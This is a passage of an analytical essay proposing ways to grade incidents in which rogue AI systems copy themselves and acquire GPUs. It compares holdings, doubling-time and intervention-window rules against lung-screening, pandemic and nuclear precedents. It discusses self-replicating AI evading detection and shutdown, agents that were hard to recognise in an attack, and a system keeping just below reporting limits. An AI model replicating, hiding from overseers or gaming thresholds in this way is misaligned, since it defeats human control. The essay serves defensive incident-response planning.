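| 250 mm³ | 6 months | 45 days |
| 500 mm³ | 3 months | 30 days |

This is the formula for the time to the danger threshold, applied to tumours. In a Korean study, none of the adenocarcinomas, a common type of lung cancer, doubled in 30 days or less. So a lung nodule's size alone is enough to decide how long it is safe to wait.

Nobody knows a comparable limit for AI systems. If Palisade's copies branched, their number would double every 2.2 hours, and a system growing at that rate could go from 100 GPUs to the danger threshold in 13 hours. Responders with only one count of 100 GPUs couldn't tell whether they had found B, C or something much faster than either, so they would need a second count within hours.

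### Two separate numbers: pandemics

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses its *Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF)* to score how easily a pandemic flu virus spreads and how ill it makes people, and keeps the two scores separate. The method comes from *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013).

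Early in a pandemic, officials sort transmissibility and severity into only two bands each. A reproduction number of about 1.8 or more puts the virus in the upper band for transmissibility, and a death rate above 1% of cases puts it in the upper band for severity. Other indicators, such as the share of a household that falls ill, also count. Together, the two bands place the pandemic in one of four quadrants. Once the data improve, officials use a scale of 1 to 5 for transmissibility and 1 to 7 for severity. The 2009 pandemic scored 3 and 2, while the 1918 pandemic was near the top on both.

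One reason to keep transmissibility and severity scores separate is that officials respond to them differently. If a virus spreads widely but is no more severe than seasonal flu, Reed and colleagues suggest that officials reduce transmission and prepare for absences from schools and workplaces. If it is unusually severe, officials may want early treatment for everyone who falls ill. A single score would also have hidden differences between age groups in the 2009 pandemic. People under 18 scored 5 for transmissibility and 1 for severity, while people over 65 scored 2 and 4.

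For an AI incident, the two numbers would be the resources the system holds and how fast they are growing. Large holdings might call for protecting whatever the system could attack, while fast growth might call for blocking its access to machines it hasn't reached yet.

Clinical severity measures the harm per infected person rather than the number of people infected, so the match with pandemics isn't exact. The closest AI equivalent would be the harm a system could do with each GPU, which depends on the system's capability and access. CDC separately describes a pandemic's progress in six intervals. A faithful copy of the American approach would therefore have at least three numbers: harm per GPU, growth rate and GPUs held.

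Two scores can also leave it unclear which incident to handle first. If incident A is larger and incident B is growing faster, a team that can work on only one tonight still doesn't know which to choose. A defender of using two scores could reply that officials should agree beforehand on an action for each combination. With three bands for each measure, they would have only nine combinations to discuss.

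### The intervention window as a grade

The fifth rule grades an incident by its intervention window, which is how long people could safely wait before starting to respond. No AI scale in current use works this way. The closest precedent is again lung screening, where Prokop and colleagues define their categories by the risk that a cancer will become a 2-centimetre tumour within a year.

The case for this rule is that it gives responders the information they need. Of the five rules, only this one accounts for the danger threshold and the response time, and it puts A and B on a common scale, in days.

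But the grade then depends on the responders as well as on the system. B's window is −8 days if the response takes 14 days, and one day if it takes five. The same AI system would get a lower grade in a country with a faster emergency service. The IAEA keeps the emergency response out of INES partly because countries plan differently and may take precautions that the release doesn't justify.

The grade's dependence on response time seems right to me for an alarm, because a slow team needs an earlier warning than a fast one, but it is a serious defect when comparing incidents between countries. Publishing the holdings, doubling time, threshold and response time behind each grade would help, since anyone could then recalculate the window with a standard response time.

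The danger threshold is the weakest input because nobody knows it. A threshold ten times higher would add only 3.3 days to B's window but about 300 days to A's. The rule is therefore most reliable for the fastest-growing systems, where mistakes would be hardest to correct.

### Cases A, B and C under the five rules

The bands in the table are invented. The holdings bands step down by factors of ten from the danger threshold of 6,400 GPUs. The third rule, modeled on the British lung trial, treats a system as serious if it is either large or growing fast. The last row uses a 14-day response time.

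| Rule | Low | Medium | High | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings | Under 64 GPUs | 64 to 639 | 640 or more | High | Medium | Medium |
| Doubling time | Over 30 days | 3 to 30 days | Under 3 days | Low | High | Low |
| Either one | Low on both | Medium on at least one, high on neither | High on at least one | High | High | Medium |
| Two numbers | As in the first two rows | As in the first two rows | As in the first two rows | Holdings high, growth low | Holdings medium, growth high | Holdings medium, growth low |
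| Intervention window | Over 90 days | Up to 90 days | None left | Medium | High | Low |

Case A can get any grade, depending on the rule. It already has half the GPUs needed to reach the danger threshold, so the holdings rule puts it at the top. But it is growing slowly enough that people could wait 76 days before starting a 14-day response. Whether A is a high-grade incident depends on whether the grade is meant to describe what A could do today or how soon it will get worse.

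For B, only the holdings rule gives less than the highest grade, and it does so for less than three days. This disagreement matters because those days are almost half of the time available before B passes the danger threshold on day 6.

Case C shows the drawback of using holdings at all. It has as many GPUs as B, so the holdings rule gives them the same grade. The either-one rule grades C below B, but C's 100 GPUs keep it at medium however slowly it grows. The doubling-time rule gives C the lowest grade, but it gives the same grade to A, which has 32 times as many GPUs.

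The either-one rule gives A and B the same grade. This is enough for deciding whether to notify somebody, but it helps little in deciding which incident to deal with first. The two-number rule also leaves A and B unranked, but it shows how they differ. It also grades both as more severe than C, since each is worse than C on one measure and no better on the other.

Only the window rule gives each of the three cases a different grade, partly because of where its bands begin and end. If the medium band ended at 60 days instead of 90, A would get the lowest grade, as C does.

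### Does growth belong in a measure of severity?

The choice of rule reflects a disagreement about what "severe" means. One view is that growth measures urgency and shouldn't change the record of how bad an incident was. The other is that severity includes the harm an incident is on course to cause.

The nuclear scale is the best published example of the first view. If a large release is possible but hasn't happened, the IAEA expects the provisional rating to reflect what has occurred so far. Someone who wanted the same for AI could point out that a forecast may never come true. If B kept doubling, it would have 1.6 million GPUs after two weeks, but defenders might stop it on day 3, when it has 800. A severity record based on the forecast would then describe an enormous incident that never happened.

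The pandemic framework is closer to the second view, since CDC describes its purpose as determining how bad a pandemic will be. Looking ahead is useful because the early harm can be a small part of the total. Reed and colleagues note that the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, in late spring, accounted for only about 5% to 8% of its first-year burden in most of the United States, so grading the pandemic by the harm up to then would have missed more than 90% of that burden.

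The AI scale by Stix and colleagues is also closer to the second view, because it includes how hard it would be to interrupt the "harm trajectory". But in practice, their scores come from estimates of total economic loss.

Each side can cite cases where the other's rule gives a silly answer. Suppose a system has started a process that will wipe 10,000 computers in an hour unless someone stops it. If nobody can, it would be odd to call the incident minor for the next 59 minutes. But if an engineer can stop it by pressing a key, it would be just as odd to record 10,000 lost computers.

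These examples differ in whether people can still prevent the harm. One compromise would be to count harm toward severity once it is too late to prevent, and toward urgency until then. If the response takes 14 days and nothing can slow the growth, B is certain to pass the danger threshold, so its severity would include the resulting harm. A is not certain to pass it, so its possible future growth would affect only its urgency.

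This distinction is appealing but hard to apply during an incident. A faster response might become available, growth might stop for reasons nobody foresaw, and officials could have an incentive to describe their failures as unpreventable. The distinction also makes severity depend on response time, which the first side wanted to avoid.

INES offers a simpler compromise. Most nuclear events cause no actual harm, so a scale based only on actual consequences would rate all of them at zero. INES therefore also rates events on what could have happened, but caps those ratings at Level 3. An AI scale could have a similar cap, so that fast growth alone would raise an incident to a middle level and only actual harm or large holdings could raise it further.

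A cap protects the meaning of the highest levels, but it could delay the response to B. B would get a middle grade immediately because of its growth, and would keep that grade until its holdings were dangerously large. If officials need a top-level grade before they can act, they would have to wait until then.

### An alarm, a legal report or a statistic

The disagreement gets easier once people say what the grade is for.

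An **alarm** has to sound before a system becomes dangerous, so it should use the growth rate, and some false alarms are acceptable. The window rule suits this purpose best, provided responders have a rough idea of the threshold and at least two counts. Before the second count, they can't calculate a window and have to rely on holdings, much as doctors rely on size after a first scan.

A **legal report** needs a rule that a company and a regulator would apply in the same way. The window is a poor choice because a company could avoid reporting by assuming a high threshold or a fast response. A rule such as "640 GPUs, or a doubling time under three days" is harder to dispute. It would require reports on A and B but not on C.

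The growth criterion still needs a minimum size and a minimum period. Otherwise, a company would have to report every system that went from one unauthorised account to two overnight. A fixed limit also gives a system, or its developer, a reason to stay just below it.

Growth could also affect the reporting deadline. The IAEA encourages countries to share news of nuclear events at Level 2 or above within 24 hours if possible. In 24 hours, A and C grow by less than 1%, while B doubles. A law could allow a day to report most incidents and an hour or two to report any system that doubles in less than three days.

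There is a strong argument for keeping growth out of the grade if the grades will later be used for statistics. Suppose researchers want to know whether fast-growing incidents do more harm. If growth already raises the grade, fast incidents will have higher grades by definition, so the grades can't show whether those incidents do more harm. The researchers would do better with separate columns for peak holdings, the fastest measured growth, the harm done and the response time.

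A single incident could then reasonably have three different grades. If defenders stopped B on day 3, the alarm would have been at its highest level, the company would have had a duty to report, and the statistics would show a peak of 800 GPUs and perhaps no harm. These grades are consistent, but the public might think they contradict each other. Under INES, early ratings are labelled provisional and countries are expected to explain any difference from the final rating, which addresses part of the problem. An AI scale could also use different names for the alarm level and the severity level so that people don't confuse them.

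### Large systems that don't grow

One objection to focusing on growth is that a large, static system may be more dangerous than any small, growing one. Suppose a system has 6,000 GPUs and isn't trying to get more. Its growth rate is zero, so it will never reach the danger threshold and its intervention window is infinite. The doubling-time and window rules both give it the lowest grade, although it has 60 times as much computing power as B.

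Lung doctors allow for this. In the Australian screening programme, a nodule that stays the same size normally moves to a lower risk category, but McCusker and colleagues exclude nodules that persist in the larger airways, which count as high risk even when stable. Under the European recommendations, a team of specialists reviews any nodule whose diameter has increased by more than 5 millimetres since the first scan, however slowly it grew.

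The objection is correct about the present. If both systems attacked tonight, the one with 6,000 GPUs could probably do more damage, assuming the two were equally capable. But the objection doesn't hold for every small system, because B would overtake the static system in just under six days if it kept doubling. A system can also stop growing for a while and then start again, so "static" may describe only the past week.

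The window formula has a worse problem with systems already past the threshold. Suppose a system has 12,800 GPUs and defenders are halving its holdings every 30 days. The doubling time is then −30 days, and the number of doublings left is −1. Multiplying the two gives 30 days. This is how long the system will take to fall below the threshold, but it looks like the time left before the system reaches it.

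Adding a limit on holdings to the window rule would fix both problems. Any system above the danger threshold would get the highest grade whatever its growth rate, and any system above, say, half the threshold would get at least a medium grade. Case A is exactly at half, so its grade wouldn't change, while the static system with 6,000 GPUs would move up from low to medium.

The limit would miss a small system that isn't growing but has unusual access, such as a single administrator account for a hospital network. Catching such a system requires a separate criterion for access.

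### Whether growth limits itself

Another objection is that fast growth is less alarming than it looks because large operations attract attention. In a 2024 online debate about self-copying AI, one participant argued that the more work such systems do, the easier they are to detect and shut down. If so, growth would slow as holdings increased, and a grade based on projecting the early doubling time forward would be too high.

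The other side in that debate largely accepted that the world could limit the scale of such systems. But they thought that AI systems of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even if countries made a concerted effort, and compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often survived such efforts. They didn't claim that rogue systems could gain even 5% of the world's GPUs, or that survival alone would let them do great damage.

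The two positions are compatible. A system could level off because people keep finding parts of it and still never disappear. Grading depends on whether it levels off above or below the danger threshold, and neither side had data on that.

A simple model shows when being noticed would help. Suppose each GPU that a system holds has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of giving it away, so a system with 1,000 GPUs has roughly a 10% chance of discovery each day. If holdings double every D days, the chance that somebody notices the system before it reaches the threshold is

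1 − e^(−0.0001 × D × (S* − S₀) ÷ ln 2)

where S₀ is the current holdings and S* the threshold. For A and C, this is practically 100%. For B it is about 60%, because B spends so little time at each size. Attention limits slow systems much better than fast ones, which is the opposite of what one would want.

Discovery also tends to come late. About two in five discoveries of B would happen on the last day before the threshold. If responders needed two days to stop B, they would have to notice it by day 4, and the chance of that is only about 19%. If they needed 14 days, any discovery after the start would be too late.

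The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and the real chance may not rise in proportion to size. The group of attacking agents in the Hugging Face incident was large but not easy to recognise. Its roughly 700 agents looked like one from the outside, and the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came about 11 days after the first message on the July board.

Self-limiting growth is therefore a reason to lower a grade only when there is evidence of it in that incident, such as several consecutive counts showing that the doubling time is getting longer while the search stays equally thorough. Waiting for that evidence does little harm when the system is slow, but for B, three daily counts would use up two of the six days.
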